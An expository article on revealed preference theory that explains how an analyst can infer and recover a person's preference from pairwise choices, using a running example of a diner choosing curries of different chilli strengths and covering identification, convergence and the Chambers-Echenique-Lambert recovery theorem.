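# Inferring preferences from pairwise choices over lotteries, consumption streams and menus

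## What a choice between two options reveals

In a pairwise choice, a person picks one of two options. Economists and psychologists use such choices to infer her preference, meaning how she ranks all the options she might face, including those nobody has offered her. This inference belongs to revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that works out what people want from what they choose.

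Suppose an analyst asks Ruth to make four choices. The first is between 40 dollars for certain and a coin toss that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. Both options are lotteries, because their probabilities are known. The second is between a bet that pays 50 dollars if it rains tomorrow and one that pays 50 dollars if the wind is strong, and she isn't told the odds of either. Economists call such a bet an act, meaning a plan that gives an outcome for each state of the world. For the third choice, she can take 500 dollars now and another 500 in a year, or 1,050 dollars in six months. Each schedule of payments is a stream. Finally, she books a table at one of two restaurants, where she will order when she arrives. The first serves only fish, and the second serves fish and steak. Here she is choosing between menus, which are sets of options from which she chooses later.

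Ruth chooses between two options all four times, but the analyst hopes to learn something different each time: her attitude to risk, her beliefs about the weather, how patient she is, and whether she likes to keep her options open.

### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The domain is the set of options being compared. A preference on a domain is a relation ≽, where x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y. Ruth strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, if x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. She is indifferent between them, written x ~ y, if each is at least as good as the other.

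A preference is complete if it ranks every pair of options, with ties allowed. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. Textbooks usually include both properties in the definition, as does Border's *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand*. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) assumes completeness and continuity but not transitivity, so some of its results also cover people with cyclic preferences.

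Continuity means that if x is not at least as good as y, the same holds for all pairs close enough to that one. If Ruth strictly prefers the sure 40 dollars to the coin toss, she also prefers some slightly smaller sum to it. Without continuity, an answer about one pair would carry no information about nearby pairs, and the analyst could not use any finite list of questions to learn about pairs not on the list.

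A utility function u represents a preference if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Only a transitive preference can have one, because ≥ is transitive on numbers. Every complete, transitive and continuous preference has a continuous utility function if its domain is metric (has a notion of distance) and contains a countable set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every option.

Utility in this sense is ordinal. If Ruth ranks steak above fish above soup, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent her preference and so do 1000, 2, −5. Any strictly increasing transformation of u represents the same preference. Utility is cardinal when the only transformations that preserve the preference are changes of zero point and unit, which replace u with au + b (with a > 0). The utility of prizes is cardinal if Ruth ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the prizes.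 Suppose 0, 40 and 100 dollars have utilities 0, 0.6 and 1. A sure 40 dollars then scores 0.6, and a coin toss between 0 and 100 dollars scores 0.5. Squaring the three utilities keeps the prizes in the same order, but the sure 40 dollars now scores 0.36 and the coin toss still scores 0.5, so the model predicts that Ruth will take the coin toss instead. The utilities of prizes are cardinal because the analyst assumes the expected utility formula, and without that assumption Ruth's choices give only an ordinal ranking of lotteries.

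### One pick leaves ties hidden

Ruth takes the 40 dollars. She may strictly prefer it, or she may have been indifferent and had to take something. The analyst sees only the option she chose and cannot tell strict preference from a tie, a problem called partial observability. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, an earlier version of the same paper, explain that this happens in practice because an experimenter who hands over the option the subject prefers will normally insist that the subject name just one.

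There are two standards for saying that a preference fits the data. A preference weakly rationalizes the choices if each chosen option is at least as good as the rejected one. It strongly rationalizes them if, in addition, x is strictly better wherever Ruth picked x alone, and the two options tie wherever she would have accepted either. The strong standard makes sense only if the analyst can observe ties. In *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Quah, Nishimura and Ok (2014) trace the two standards to separate literatures. Theoretical work mostly followed Marcel Richter, who in 1966 assumed that we see everything a person would be willing to choose from a set, while empirical work on consumers followed Sydney Afriat, who in 1967 assumed that we see one such choice.

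The choice of standard matters when picks form a cycle. Suppose Ruth picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. No transitive preference fits these picks under the strong standard, but one does under the weak standard, because she may be indifferent among all three. In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) draw the underlying logical distinction between failing to observe that someone weakly prefers z to x and observing that she does not. They write the testable form of transitivity with a separate symbol for the observed absence of a preference, which a pick alone never establishes.

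Total indifference, the preference that ranks all options equally, is complete, transitive and continuous, and it weakly rationalizes every possible set of choices. Asking more questions therefore cannot rule it out. Kubler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2020), in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data*, dismiss unrestricted rationalization as uninteresting for this reason. The analyst has to specify beforehand which preferences she is prepared to attribute to Ruth, and this set is the admissible class.

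Under a modest restriction on preferences, one choice can reveal a strict preference between two options that were never offered. Suppose an analyst studies payment plans with one payment now and one in a year, and assumes that preferences are transitive and that more money at both dates is strictly better. These assumptions rule out indifference among all plans. If Ruth picks 300 dollars now and 300 later over 100 now and 550 later, the analyst may conclude that she strictly prefers 310 and 310 to 90 and 540, because the first plan pays more at both dates than the one she chose and the second pays less at both dates than the one she rejected. Kubler and colleagues use this argument to show that finitely many pairwise choices can establish a strict preference between two given bundles of goods if preferences are monotone (more is better) and continuous.

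The restriction came from the analyst, though, not from Ruth. Hardly anyone would object to it for sums of money. But Chambers and colleagues point out that when people choose among lotteries over places at different schools, monotonicity would unreasonably require everyone to agree on which school is best.

### Uniqueness, identification, recovery

Economists use "identified" in at least two senses, and readers can easily mistake a result about either for a result about estimates from real data. It helps to have separate names for the two senses and for estimation.

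Uniqueness of a representation is about how many utility functions (with their beliefs or discount factors) would represent Ruth's preference, assuming the analyst already knows all of it. The question doesn't involve any choices. In an expected-utility model, the utility function over prizes is unique up to its zero point and unit. In decision theory, "identified" usually means unique in this sense, and Chambers and colleagues remark that work in the field tends to presume access to the full preference.

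From here on, identification concerns complete data, meaning that Ruth has answered every question of the kind under study, even if there are infinitely many. Her preference is identified if no two members of the admissible class are consistent with all those answers. This can fail even for sums between 0 and 100 dollars. Suppose Ruth always takes the larger sum. She may always prefer more money, or she may prefer more only up to 50 dollars, be indifferent among all sums above 50, and happen to take the larger whenever she is indifferent. Both preferences are continuous and transitive, and both weakly rationalize all her answers, so if the class includes both, complete data cannot determine which is hers. Excluding preferences with such thick bands of ties avoids this problem, which is roughly what a condition called local strictness does. *Revealed preference and identification* (Gorno,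 2019) studies the identification problem in general, finds that partial observability makes it much harder, and gives joint conditions on the class of preferences and the decision problems under which identification succeeds.

Recovery concerns finite data. The analyst picks some admissible preference that fits Ruth's answers so far, and recovery requires this estimate to approach Ruth's true preference as the answers accumulate. Chambers and colleagues show that identification does not guarantee recovery. So even when a model's discount factor is proven to be unique, a long questionnaire may not produce an estimate close to Ruth's.

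### Purchases from a budget

Most of the older theory is about shopping. *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* (Echenique, 2019) describes the standard data set as a finite list of purchases. Each purchase consists of a price vector p and the bundle x that the consumer bought, which lists a quantity for each good. The amount she spent, p·x, counts as her income.

A purchase reveals much more than a choice between two options. A consumer who buys bundle x could have bought any bundle y that cost no more, so one purchase ranks x against infinitely many alternatives. Prices can also rule out indifference. If y cost strictly less than x, and there is always a better bundle near any given one (local non-satiation), the analyst can conclude that x is strictly better than y, because the consumer could have afforded something better than y.

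Because of this, a cycle of purchases can refute the theory even where a cycle of picks could not. Suppose apples cost 1 dollar and loaves cost 2 on Monday, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves for 10 dollars when she could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for 8. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves for 10 dollars when she could have bought Monday's bundle for 8. If her preferences are locally non-satiated, these purchases imply that she strictly prefers each bundle to the other, which is impossible.

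The general test is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. It forbids any chain of purchases in which each bundle was chosen when the next was affordable and the last was chosen when the first was strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem of 1967 states that a finite data set passes this test exactly when some locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes it, in which case an increasing, concave one does too. No finite set of purchases can therefore refute concavity (roughly, diminishing returns).

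Passing the test still leaves much about the preference unknown. In 1982, Hal Varian used Afriat's result to put bounds on the set of preferences that fit the observed choices. Andreu Mas-Colell had gone further in 1978 by sampling a demand function, which gives the bundle bought at every combination of prices and income, at more and more budgets. He showed that, under two conditions, any sequence of preferences that fits the growing sample approaches the one preference behind the function. One condition governs behaviour at the boundary of the domain. The other, the income-Lipschitz condition, limits how sharply purchases may respond to a small change in income.

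The role of the income condition is easiest to see in the classical method for getting from demand back to utility, which Border (2003), in *The “Integrability Problem”*, works through. Let μ(p) be the income that would leave the consumer, at prices p, exactly as well off as in some starting situation. If the price of good i rises by a cent, she needs about a cent more for each unit of it that she buys, so

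∂μ/∂pᵢ = xᵢ(p, μ).

The right-hand side of the differential equation is the observed demand. Solving the equation from each starting point gives an income at one fixed set of prices, and ranking these incomes orders the bundles. For a consumer who always spends 40 per cent of her income on the first of two goods, this procedure gives the utility function x₁^0.4 · x₂^0.6, up to a constant factor. A bound on income effects ensures that each starting point has only one solution. In general, a differential equation can have more than one solution from the same starting point. For example, both y = 0 and y = t³ satisfy y′ = 3y^(2/3) with y(0) = 0.

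### Shapley's example

Two different preferences can have the same demand, so demand does not always reveal the preference. Lloyd Shapley found an example, which Mas-Colell (1977) presented in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*.

The marginal rate of substitution is the rate at which the consumer would trade a little of one good for another and be no worse off. On a graph of two goods, it is the slope of the indifference curve, the line of bundles the consumer likes exactly as much as a given one. A shopper whose indifference curves are smooth buys where that slope matches the ratio of the prices, so a purchase reveals the slope at the bundle she bought but gives little direct information about the rest of the curve. Chambers and colleagues explain that Shapley's two preferences have equal slopes at the sampled points, and note that the example poses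 no difficulty for pairwise choice.

If two preferences differ, there are bundles x and y such that x is strictly better than y under the first preference and y is at least as good as x under the second. If the second preference is indifferent between them, adding a small enough amount of every good to y makes y strictly better under the second, because more is better, while x remains strictly better under the first, by continuity. A shopper's choice from that pair then shows which of the two preferences is not hers.

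An analyst who sees only purchases from budgets cannot offer a choice between just x and y. Any budget that contains both also contains many other bundles, and the shopper will probably buy one of those. The analyst can only link x to y through a chain of purchases, each bundle bought when the next was cheaper. Kubler and colleagues prove, under their own Lipschitz condition, that such a chain exists whenever x is strictly better and preferences are continuous, monotone and strictly convex (mixtures of equally good bundles are better than either). They also show that the Lipschitz condition cannot be dropped, which surprises them because no finite set of purchases could test it. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (2024) credits Hosoya (2020) with a related theorem, that the income-Lipschitz property guarantees uniqueness within the class of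 upper semi-continuous preferences, which satisfy one half of the continuity requirement.

### Options without prices

Economists have extended the budget framework to some choices involving risk or waiting by redefining the goods, as Echenique's survey describes. The goods can be dollars that arrive if it rains ("rain dollars"), dollars that arrive if it is sunny ("sun dollars"), or dollars that arrive next year, each with its own price. The theory then makes testable predictions. For example, a risk-averse consumer who maximizes expected utility will buy more rain dollars than sun dollars only if she thinks rain is more likely or rain dollars are cheaper. If Ruth could buy weather-contingent dollars at posted prices, the older theorems would apply to her with little change.

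Her four questions had no prices in them. A lottery, written as a list of probabilities, is also hard to treat as a basket of goods. The probabilities must add up to one, so a higher chance of one prize means a lower chance of another, and no lottery offers more of everything. There is no income to vary and no unspent money from which to infer that a preference is strict. Menus are even less like baskets of goods. There is no intermediate menu between one with fish and one with fish and steak on which to measure a slope, so the differential equation that recovers utility from demand cannot be applied. The two conditions in Mas-Colell's 1978 result apply to demand functions, and Chambers and colleagues find no counterpart to them in pairwise choice.

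In the shop, prices gave the analyst her strict comparisons, but with pairs she has to get them from assumptions about which preferences are admissible. For streams of money, she can assume that more at every date is better. For money lotteries, she can assume that moving probability from smaller sums to larger ones is an improvement. For menus, the natural assumption is that a longer menu is at least as good as a shorter one, but this fails if Ruth is trying to give up steak and would rather not see it on the menu.

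## Why large finite data sets can still mislead

A kitchen cooks curries of every strength from 0 (no chilli) to 1 (the hottest), and Ruth always prefers the hotter of two. An analyst who doesn't know this offers her two strengths at a time and records her pick. With chilli, unlike money, the analyst can't safely assume that more is better, so she assumes only that Ruth's preference is complete, transitive and continuous.

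If Ruth could answer an infinite list of well-spread questions, these assumptions would determine her preference exactly, but after any finite number of answers, preferences that have very little in common with hers can still satisfy the assumptions and fit everything she has said.

### Infinitely many answers

Suppose the analyst asks about every pair of fractions between 0 and 1. The fractions are dense, meaning that there is one as close as she likes to any given strength. They are also countable, so she can ask about the pairs one at a time and reach each one eventually. Chambers and colleagues use the term "limiting data" for Ruth's preference over everything on such a list. They prove that if two continuous, transitive preferences agree on every pair from a dense list, ties included, they agree everywhere, as long as the domain is connected (all in one piece).

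To see why, suppose the two preferences agree on the list but disagree about some pair x and y. They can't rank x and y in opposite strict orders, because by continuity both rankings would extend to all nearby pairs, and some of those are on the list, where the preferences agree. So one preference must rank x strictly above y while the other has them tied. In a connected domain there are options strictly between x and y, and the list contains two of them, w and z, with x ≻ w ≻ z ≻ y under the first preference. The other preference must also have w ≻ z, because both are on the list, and it can't strictly reverse x and w, or z and y. By transitivity it ranks x strictly above y, which contradicts the tie.

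The argument fails if the domain has a gap. Suppose another kitchen sells mild curries with strengths from 0 to 1 and hot ones with strengths from 2 to 3. Ruth has compared every pair that includes neither strength 1 nor strength 2, and she always preferred the hotter curry. She may strictly prefer 2 to 1 or be indifferent between them. Both preferences are continuous and agree with all her answers, and there is no curry between 1 and 2 whose comparisons could rule out indifference.

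Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, prove that the theorem also holds for acts that pay a money lottery in each state of the world. The theorem assumes that the analyst can see ties. If she sees only one pick from each pair, preferences must also be locally strict.

Nobody can answer infinitely many questions one by one, but in theory an experimenter can still elicit all the choices with a method that Chambers and colleagues trace to Maurice Allais. Ruth writes down in advance what she would choose from every pair. A random device then picks one pair, the kth with probability 1/2ᵏ, and she gets what she wrote down for it. Under mild assumptions, she does best to report every choice truthfully. But the incentive to do so soon becomes tiny, because the twentieth pair is picked only about once in a million draws.

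### Finitely many answers

Continuity guarantees that Ruth's strict preference between two curries also holds for nearby pairs, but it doesn't determine how near those pairs must be. This doesn't matter on an infinite dense list, which includes strengths arbitrarily close to each curry. A finite list leaves gaps between strengths, and her preference can vary in any continuous way within a gap.

Suppose Ruth prefers hotter curries, and those she has tasted so far range in strength from 0.01 to 0.99. A continuous preference can match all her answers but reverse below 0.01, so that a curry with no chilli (strength 0) is the best of all, strictly better than one of strength 1. Chambers and colleagues point out that such a preference exists after any finite number of questions. But every continuous preference that agrees with her on all fractions strictly between 0 and 1 ranks 1 at least as high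 as 0.

The analyst can refute this preference by asking about milder curries. But another preference, which reverses direction at an even lower strength, fits the longer list too. The analyst can refute any one wrong preference with a finite set of questions (leaving aside preferences with thick ties), but no finite set is enough to refute them all.

### When two preferences are close

To say whether her estimates approach Ruth's preference, the analyst needs to define what it means for preferences to converge. Economists normally use closed convergence, which goes back to work by Yakar Kannai and Werner Hildenbrand in 1970. Roughly, the limit contains a comparison "x is at least as good as y" exactly when the estimates contain comparisons that come ever closer to it. Formally, a sequence of preferences ≽ₙ converges to ≽ if two conditions hold:

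1. Whenever x ≽ y, there are pairs (xₙ, yₙ) that converge to (x, y) and satisfy xₙ ≽ₙ yₙ for every n.
2. Whenever pairs that satisfy xₙ ≽ₙ yₙ converge to (x, y), even if only along a subsequence, x ≽ y.

Condition 2 implies that if x is strictly better than y in the limit, then late enough estimates also rank everything close to x strictly above everything close to y. In other words, people with similar preferences choose alike from similar pairs. Chambers and colleagues consider this necessary for learning from finite data, which is hard to dispute because the analyst must use answers about some pairs to predict choices from others. Under their assumptions, closed convergence is the least demanding notion of convergence with this property.

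Strict preferences in the estimates can become ties in the limit. But if x is at least as good as y in every estimate from some point on (x ≽ₙ y), then x is also at least as good as y in the limit (x ≽ y). This suits data in which ties are hidden.

Closed convergence is easy to picture for curries. Each pair (x, y) is a point in a square, and a preference is the region where x ≽ y. Ruth's preference is the triangle where x is at least as large as y, and total indifference is the whole square. Two preferences are close if every point of each region lies near some point of the other. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point of the other. On a domain like this one, convergence in Hausdorff distance is equivalent to closed convergence.

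All of this depends on which options the analyst regards as close to each other. *Final Topology for Preference Spaces* (2020) emphasizes that this outside judgement affects which preferences count as close. The judgement is easy with chilli, but with lotteries the analyst has to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of death is close to no chance at all.

### A rival that fits every answer

Chambers and colleagues give an example on the interval from 0 to 1 in which the estimates converge to the wrong preference. For each whole number k from 2 upwards, they define a rival to Ruth's preference by a utility function that equals 1 at strength 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at strength 1/k, and rises in a straight line to 1 at strength 1:

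uₖ(x) = 1 − kx for x ≤ 1/k,

uₖ(x) = (kx − 1)/(k − 1) for x > 1/k.

Someone with this preference likes a curry without chilli as much as the hottest one, and likes a curry with a faint trace of chilli least. The preference is continuous and transitive, and has no thick ties. For k = 10, the turning point is at 0.1. This rival preference compares with Ruth's choices as follows.

| Strengths offered | Ruth's pick | Rival's utilities, in the same order | Does the rival fit? |
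|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.22 and 0.67 | yes |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 and 0.11 | yes |
| 0.05 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.78 | yes |
| 0.05 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.33 | no |
| 0.02 and 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.8 and 0.2 | no |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | only as a tie |

The rival fits every pair in which both strengths are at least 0.1. If both are below 0.1, it ranks them in the wrong order. If the milder strength x is below 0.1 and the hotter strength y is above 0.1, the rival fits only when y is at least 1 − 9x.

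If the analyst uses the ten strengths 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the rival fits all 45 of Ruth's answers. If the analyst moves to hundredths, from 0.01 to 1, the rival with k = 100 fits all 4,950. As long as she never offers strength 0, a large enough k will fit all the answers at every stage, even if her list of strengths becomes dense as she adds to it.

As k grows, the rival's utility at any fixed strength x above 0 approaches x, which is a correct utility for Ruth, while its utility at 0 stays at 1. Since uₖ(0) = 1 is the highest utility, 0 is at least as good as any other strength y for every k, and so also in the limit. Strength 1/k has the lowest utility, so y is at least as good as 1/k for every k. Because 1/k approaches 0, condition 2 makes y at least as good as 0 in the limit. The limit preference is therefore indifferent between 0 and every other strength, but ranks those other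 strengths as Ruth does.

The limit isn't transitive, because 0 ties with both 0.5 and 1 although 1 is strictly better than 0.5, so no utility function represents it. It also violates local strictness, because 0 is at least as good as 1 but the first option isn't strictly better in any pair near (0, 1). A sequence of preferences without thick ties can therefore converge to a preference that has them.

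In Hausdorff distance, this error is as large as it can be for a complete preference. Every rival has 0 at least as good as 1, and the point (0, 1) is about 0.71 from the nearest point of Ruth's triangle. Increasing k doesn't reduce that distance. But if the analyst draws two strengths at random, evenly between 0 and 1, the rival disagrees with Ruth with probability 1/k. With k = 1,000, it would predict 999 out of 1,000 picks correctly, so an analyst who cares only about average predictions could accept this error.

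### Convergence to total indifference

Asking about strength 0 rules out these rival preferences, but a preference can also differ from the true one in the other gaps, even in all of them at once. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Supplement to "Recovering Preferences from Finite Data"*, prove this for any transitive and locally strict true preference on the interval. For each finite set of answers, the analyst can choose a transitive and locally strict preference that fits perfectly, and the chosen preferences can still converge to total indifference.

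The construction gives the strengths that Ruth has compared so far utilities between −1/2 and 1/2, in the order of her preference. Between each pair of neighbouring strengths, it adds a peak of +1 a third of the way along and a trough of −1 two thirds of the way along, then joins all the points with straight lines. For example, if she has compared 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, their utilities could be −0.5, 0 and 0.5, with peaks at about 0.33 and 0.58 and troughs at about 0.42 and 0.67. This preference agrees with all three of her answers, but it ranks 0.33 above 0.75.

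As the analyst adds strengths to her list, the gaps between them shrink, and soon every strength has both a peak and a trough very close to it. For any two strengths x and y, there is a peak near x and a trough near y, so x is at least as good as y in the limit. There is also a peak near y and a trough near x, so y is at least as good as x. All strengths are therefore tied in the limit.

Each estimate ranks almost every pair strictly, but the rankings reverse over shorter and shorter distances in later estimates. In the square, each estimate's region still covers half the area, as Ruth's triangle does, but it is split into pieces so fine that every point of the square is close to it.

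These estimates can also be useless for prediction, unlike the rivals with a single turning point. The construction lets the analyst keep the utilities of all the tested strengths very close to 0. The utility of a new strength drawn at random is then spread almost evenly between −1 and +1, wherever on the scale it falls. Once the list is long, such an estimate predicts Ruth's choice between two new curries about as well as a coin toss, even though it fits every answer she has given.

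Chambers and colleagues prove that a similar problem arises for bundles of several goods with upper and lower limits on each quantity, even when the estimates reproduce all of Ruth's ties as well as her strict preferences. They divide the domain into small boxes, with at most one tested bundle in each. Within every box, the utility matches Ruth's ranking at any tested bundle, rises to +2 and falls to −2 elsewhere, and returns to 0 at the edges. As the boxes shrink, the estimates converge to total indifference, just as they do on the interval.

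### Only some fitting estimates go wrong

These existence results show that an analyst can pick a misleading estimate after every round of questions, but not that she will. Ruth's own preference also fits all her answers, and an analyst who happened to pick it each time would be right from the start. A simple rule can do just as well. If the analyst gives the tested curries utilities in the order of Ruth's choices, joins them with straight lines and extends the two end lines to 0 and 1, the utility rises all the way, so it represents Ruth's preference exactly, even after one question.

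But her answers don't justify the straight lines, because the version with peaks and troughs fits them equally well. For somebody with an odd taste in chilli, the straight lines would be wrong between the tested strengths. An analyst who prefers the straight lines is relying on a view about people's tastes, and can state it openly by restricting the admissible class. If the analyst had been entitled to assume that hotter is better, for instance, that assumption would have ruled out all the peaks and troughs.

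## Conditions that guarantee recovery

The class of admissible preferences should be narrow enough that any member that fits a long list of Ruth's answers is close to her true preference. Continuity and transitivity alone admit too many preferences for this. The class should also be wide enough for her answers to matter, which rules out assuming that hotter curry is always better, since only one preference satisfies that assumption. In 2021, Chambers and colleagues published a theorem that gives sufficient conditions for recovery.

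### The theorem

Let X be the domain and P the admissible class. The analyst works through an endless list of pairs. After n answers she picks any member of P that weakly rationalizes them, and calls it ≽ₙ. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. X is locally compact, separable and completely metrizable.
2. P is a closed set of locally strict preferences.
3. The list of pairs is exhaustive. This means that the options on it are dense in X, and that the analyst eventually offers every pair of different options that appear on it.

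If some member of P fits the answers at every stage, the estimates converge to a preference ≽* that also belongs to P. Any other sequence of estimates from P that fit the answers converges to the same ≽*.

Recovery therefore doesn't depend on how the analyst chooses among the preferences that fit. She could choose at random, or let an opponent choose the worst one each time. She doesn't need to see ties, and the preferences in P don't have to be transitive.

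The theorem doesn't assume that Ruth has a preference. If she has one and it belongs to P, the estimates converge to it. If not, either her answers at some point fit no member of P, and the analyst learns that the class was wrong, or she chooses exactly as someone with the preference ≽* might. This matters to economists who think that preferences are nothing more than choices, and who see no meaning in a preference between options that a person never chooses between. Chambers and colleagues sympathize with this view, and suggest that her choices on a countable part of the domain can define her preference over all of it by continuity.

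The analyst also need not assume the theory she wants to test. To test whether Ruth discounts future payments at a constant rate, she can choose her estimates from a much broader class of preferences. If Ruth discounts at a constant rate, the estimates converge to a preference of that kind. If they converge to a different preference, the analyst can measure how far it departs from constant discounting.

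### The domain

A domain is separable if it has a countable dense set of options. Even an endless list of questions contains only countably many options, so no list can be exhaustive without separability. Consider the streams that pay either 0 or 1 dollar each year forever, and define the distance between two streams as the largest difference between their payments in any year. There are uncountably many of these streams, and any two different ones are 1 dollar apart. Each option on the analyst's list can be within 40 cents of at most one of them, so for most of these streams she never asks about any option that close.

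Local compactness means that every option has a small region around it in which every sequence has a subsequence converging to a point in that region. Bundles with finitely many goods satisfy this, but payment streams with infinitely many dates generally don't. The proof uses local compactness to show that the set of continuous relations on X is compact, so every sequence of estimates has a convergent subsequence. Chambers and colleagues don't give an example in which dropping local compactness alone makes the theorem fail. The assumption may be stronger than necessary, because sequences of relations have convergent subsequences on any separable metric space.

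Complete metrizability means that the analyst can measure distance so that whenever the options in a sequence bunch up, they converge to an option in the domain. Positive sums of money meet this condition because she can measure distance by ratios. If she used differences instead, the sums 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on would bunch up towards zero, which isn't a positive sum. With ratios, they don't bunch up, because each is as far from the next as 2 dollars is from 1. Any locally compact domain that has a notion of distance is completely metrizable.

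### Local strictness

A preference is locally strict if, whenever x ≽ y, there are pairs (x′, y′) as close as we like to (x, y) with x′ ≻ y′. If Ruth's preference is locally strict and she is indifferent between x and y, tiny changes to the two options can make her strictly prefer either one. Kim Border and Uzi Segal introduced the condition in 1994 as a generalization of local non-satiation.

Local strictness excludes preferences with thick bands of ties, but also some without them. The kitchen sells mild curries with strengths from 0 to 1 and hot ones from 2 to 3. Suppose Ruth's favourite mild curry is 0.5, her least favourite hot curry is 2.5, and she likes every hot curry at least as much as every mild one. She may be indifferent between 0.5 and 2.5, or strictly prefer 2.5. These two preferences are identical on every other pair. If she picks 2.5 when the analyst offers her 0.5 and 2.5,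 both preferences fit every choice she will ever make.

The preference with the tie isn't locally strict. It ranks 0.5 at least as high as 2.5, but there is no nearby pair in which the mild curry is strictly better. The other preference is locally strict, so an analyst who admits only locally strict preferences can tell what Ruth's choice means.

The analyst could do without local strictness if Ruth told her about ties. Chambers and colleagues prove a separate result for bundles of goods, and for acts that pay a money lottery in each state. It applies to preferences that are transitive and continuous and never rank less above more. If the estimates reproduce Ruth's ties as well as her strict choices, they converge to her preference, even if it has thick bands of ties. This is because the analyst can use a strict choice to infer preferences over untested pairs. If Ruth strictly prefers x to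 y, she must also strictly prefer anything at least as large as x to anything no larger than y. The analyst therefore needs local strictness partly because she sees only one pick from each pair.

### Closedness

A class is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The class of all locally strict preferences isn't closed, because the rivals with a single turning point are each locally strict but their limit isn't. The two-range kitchen is another example, which Chambers and colleagues give in abstract form. Suppose the best mild curry is strictly better than the worst hot curry, by a margin that shrinks to zero along a sequence of preferences. Each preference in the sequence is locally strict, but in the limit the two curries are tied, and we have just seen that this preference isn't locally strict.

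To see what closedness contributes, suppose the analyst assumes a smaller class of preferences, in which everybody has a favourite strength p between 0 and 1 and likes other strengths less the further they are from p. Ruth, who always prefers the hotter curry, has p = 1. If she picks the hotter of two strengths x and y, p must be at least (x + y)/2. After she has compared every pair of strengths in steps of 0.1, only preferences with p between 0.95 and 1 still fit. With steps of 0.01, p must be between 0.995 and 1. This class is closed and all its members are locally strict, so the estimates converge to Ruth's preference whichever fitting preference the analyst picks at each stage.

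The analyst might instead exclude p = 1 because she doesn't believe anyone likes the hottest curry best. Each finite set of Ruth's answers would still fit some preference in the class, but no preference in the class would fit all her answers. The estimates would converge to Ruth's preference, which is outside the class.

This failure is harmless because the analyst can add p = 1 to the class, and the theorem then applies. Adding the missing limits doesn't work for the class of all locally strict preferences, because those limits, which include total indifference, aren't locally strict. She instead has to exclude enough locally strict preferences that no sequence of the remaining ones converges to a preference that isn't locally strict.

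Chambers and colleagues provide a convenient test for classes of preferences that come from a family of utility functions. Such a class is closed if the family is a compact set of continuous functions and every preference it represents is locally strict. The test relies on a theorem of Border and Segal, which says that if utility functions converge to u, and u represents a locally strict preference, then the preferences they represent converge to that preference. Without local strictness, the conclusion can fail. For example, the functions x, x/2, x/3 and so on all represent Ruth's preference for hotter curry, but they converge to the constant 0, which represents total indifference.

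For the same reason, an analyst who recovers a preference may not have recovered a utility function. Her estimate of the preference could be exactly right every time while the utility functions she uses to represent it shrink to zero. Chambers and colleagues make this point about expected utility, where economists want a particular kind of utility function, not just any that gives the right order. If preferences are continuous and strictly monotone, the analyst can always choose utility functions for her estimates that converge to a given utility function for Ruth, but not every choice converges.

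### Exhaustive questions

The tested options have to be dense because a preference can vary almost arbitrarily between them, as in the case of the peaks and troughs, unless the admissible class is narrow enough to rule this out.

A dense set of options isn't enough if the analyst doesn't pair them properly. In the two-range kitchen, she could ask Ruth to choose from each pair of mild curries on the list, and from each pair of hot ones, without learning whether Ruth prefers hot curries to mild.

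To reach every pair, she can number the options and pair each new one with all the earlier ones, which takes m(m − 1)/2 questions for the first m options. She can number the options in any order and choose that order before Ruth answers anything.

### Why the estimates converge

The proof has two parts. The first shows that at most one preference in P can fit all of Ruth's answers. Suppose A and B are different locally strict preferences. Then, for some options x and y, A ranks x at least as high as y, while B ranks y strictly above x.

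- By continuity, B also ranks y′ strictly above x′ for every pair (x′, y′) close enough to (x, y).
- By local strictness, A ranks x′ strictly above y′ for at least one of those pairs. A and B now have opposite strict rankings of x′ and y′.
- By continuity again, they have opposite strict rankings of all pairs close enough to (x′, y′). Because the list is dense, one of these pairs consists of two options a and b from the list, with a strictly better under A and b strictly better under B.
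- The analyst eventually offers a and b. If Ruth picks a, B doesn't fit, and if she picks b, A doesn't fit.

This argument does not require transitivity or a connected domain, both of which the previous section's result about dense lists needed because it allowed preferences with thick ties. Here, local strictness ensures that if two preferences disagree anywhere, they disagree strictly on some pair, so a single choice from that pair rules out one of them.

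The second part uses the set Pₙ of all preferences in P that fit the first n answers. Each new answer can only remove preferences, so Pₙ₊₁ lies inside Pₙ. Each Pₙ is closed, because if x is at least as good as y in every preference of a convergent sequence, the same is true in the limit. Pₙ is therefore compact, since it is a closed subset of the compact set of all continuous relations.

Nested, nonempty compact sets have at least one member in common, so some preference ≽* fits every answer. By the first part of the proof, it is the only one. In the class with favourite strengths, the sets Pₙ correspond to intervals such as [0.95, 1] and [0.995, 1], and p = 1 is the only value in all of them. If the analyst excludes p = 1, the intervals lose their right endpoint and no value is in all of them, though none is empty.

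It remains to show that any sequence of fitting estimates converges to ≽*. Suppose infinitely many estimates were at least some fixed distance ε > 0 from ≽*. Then, for every n, the members of Pₙ at least ε from ≽* would form a nonempty compact set. These sets would be nested, so they would have a common member. It would fit every answer and differ from ≽*, which the first part of the proof rules out.

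### Comparisons on which everyone agrees

Chambers and colleagues show that the analyst can often get closedness and local strictness from a dominance relation, which ranks some pairs of options the same way for everybody. This saves the work of checking both properties afresh for every domain. The notation x ▷ y means that x dominates y. No option dominates itself. A preference is strictly monotone if x ▷ y implies x ≻ y. For bundles, the obvious choice is that x dominates y if x contains more of every good. Streams, money lotteries and menus need their own dominance relations.

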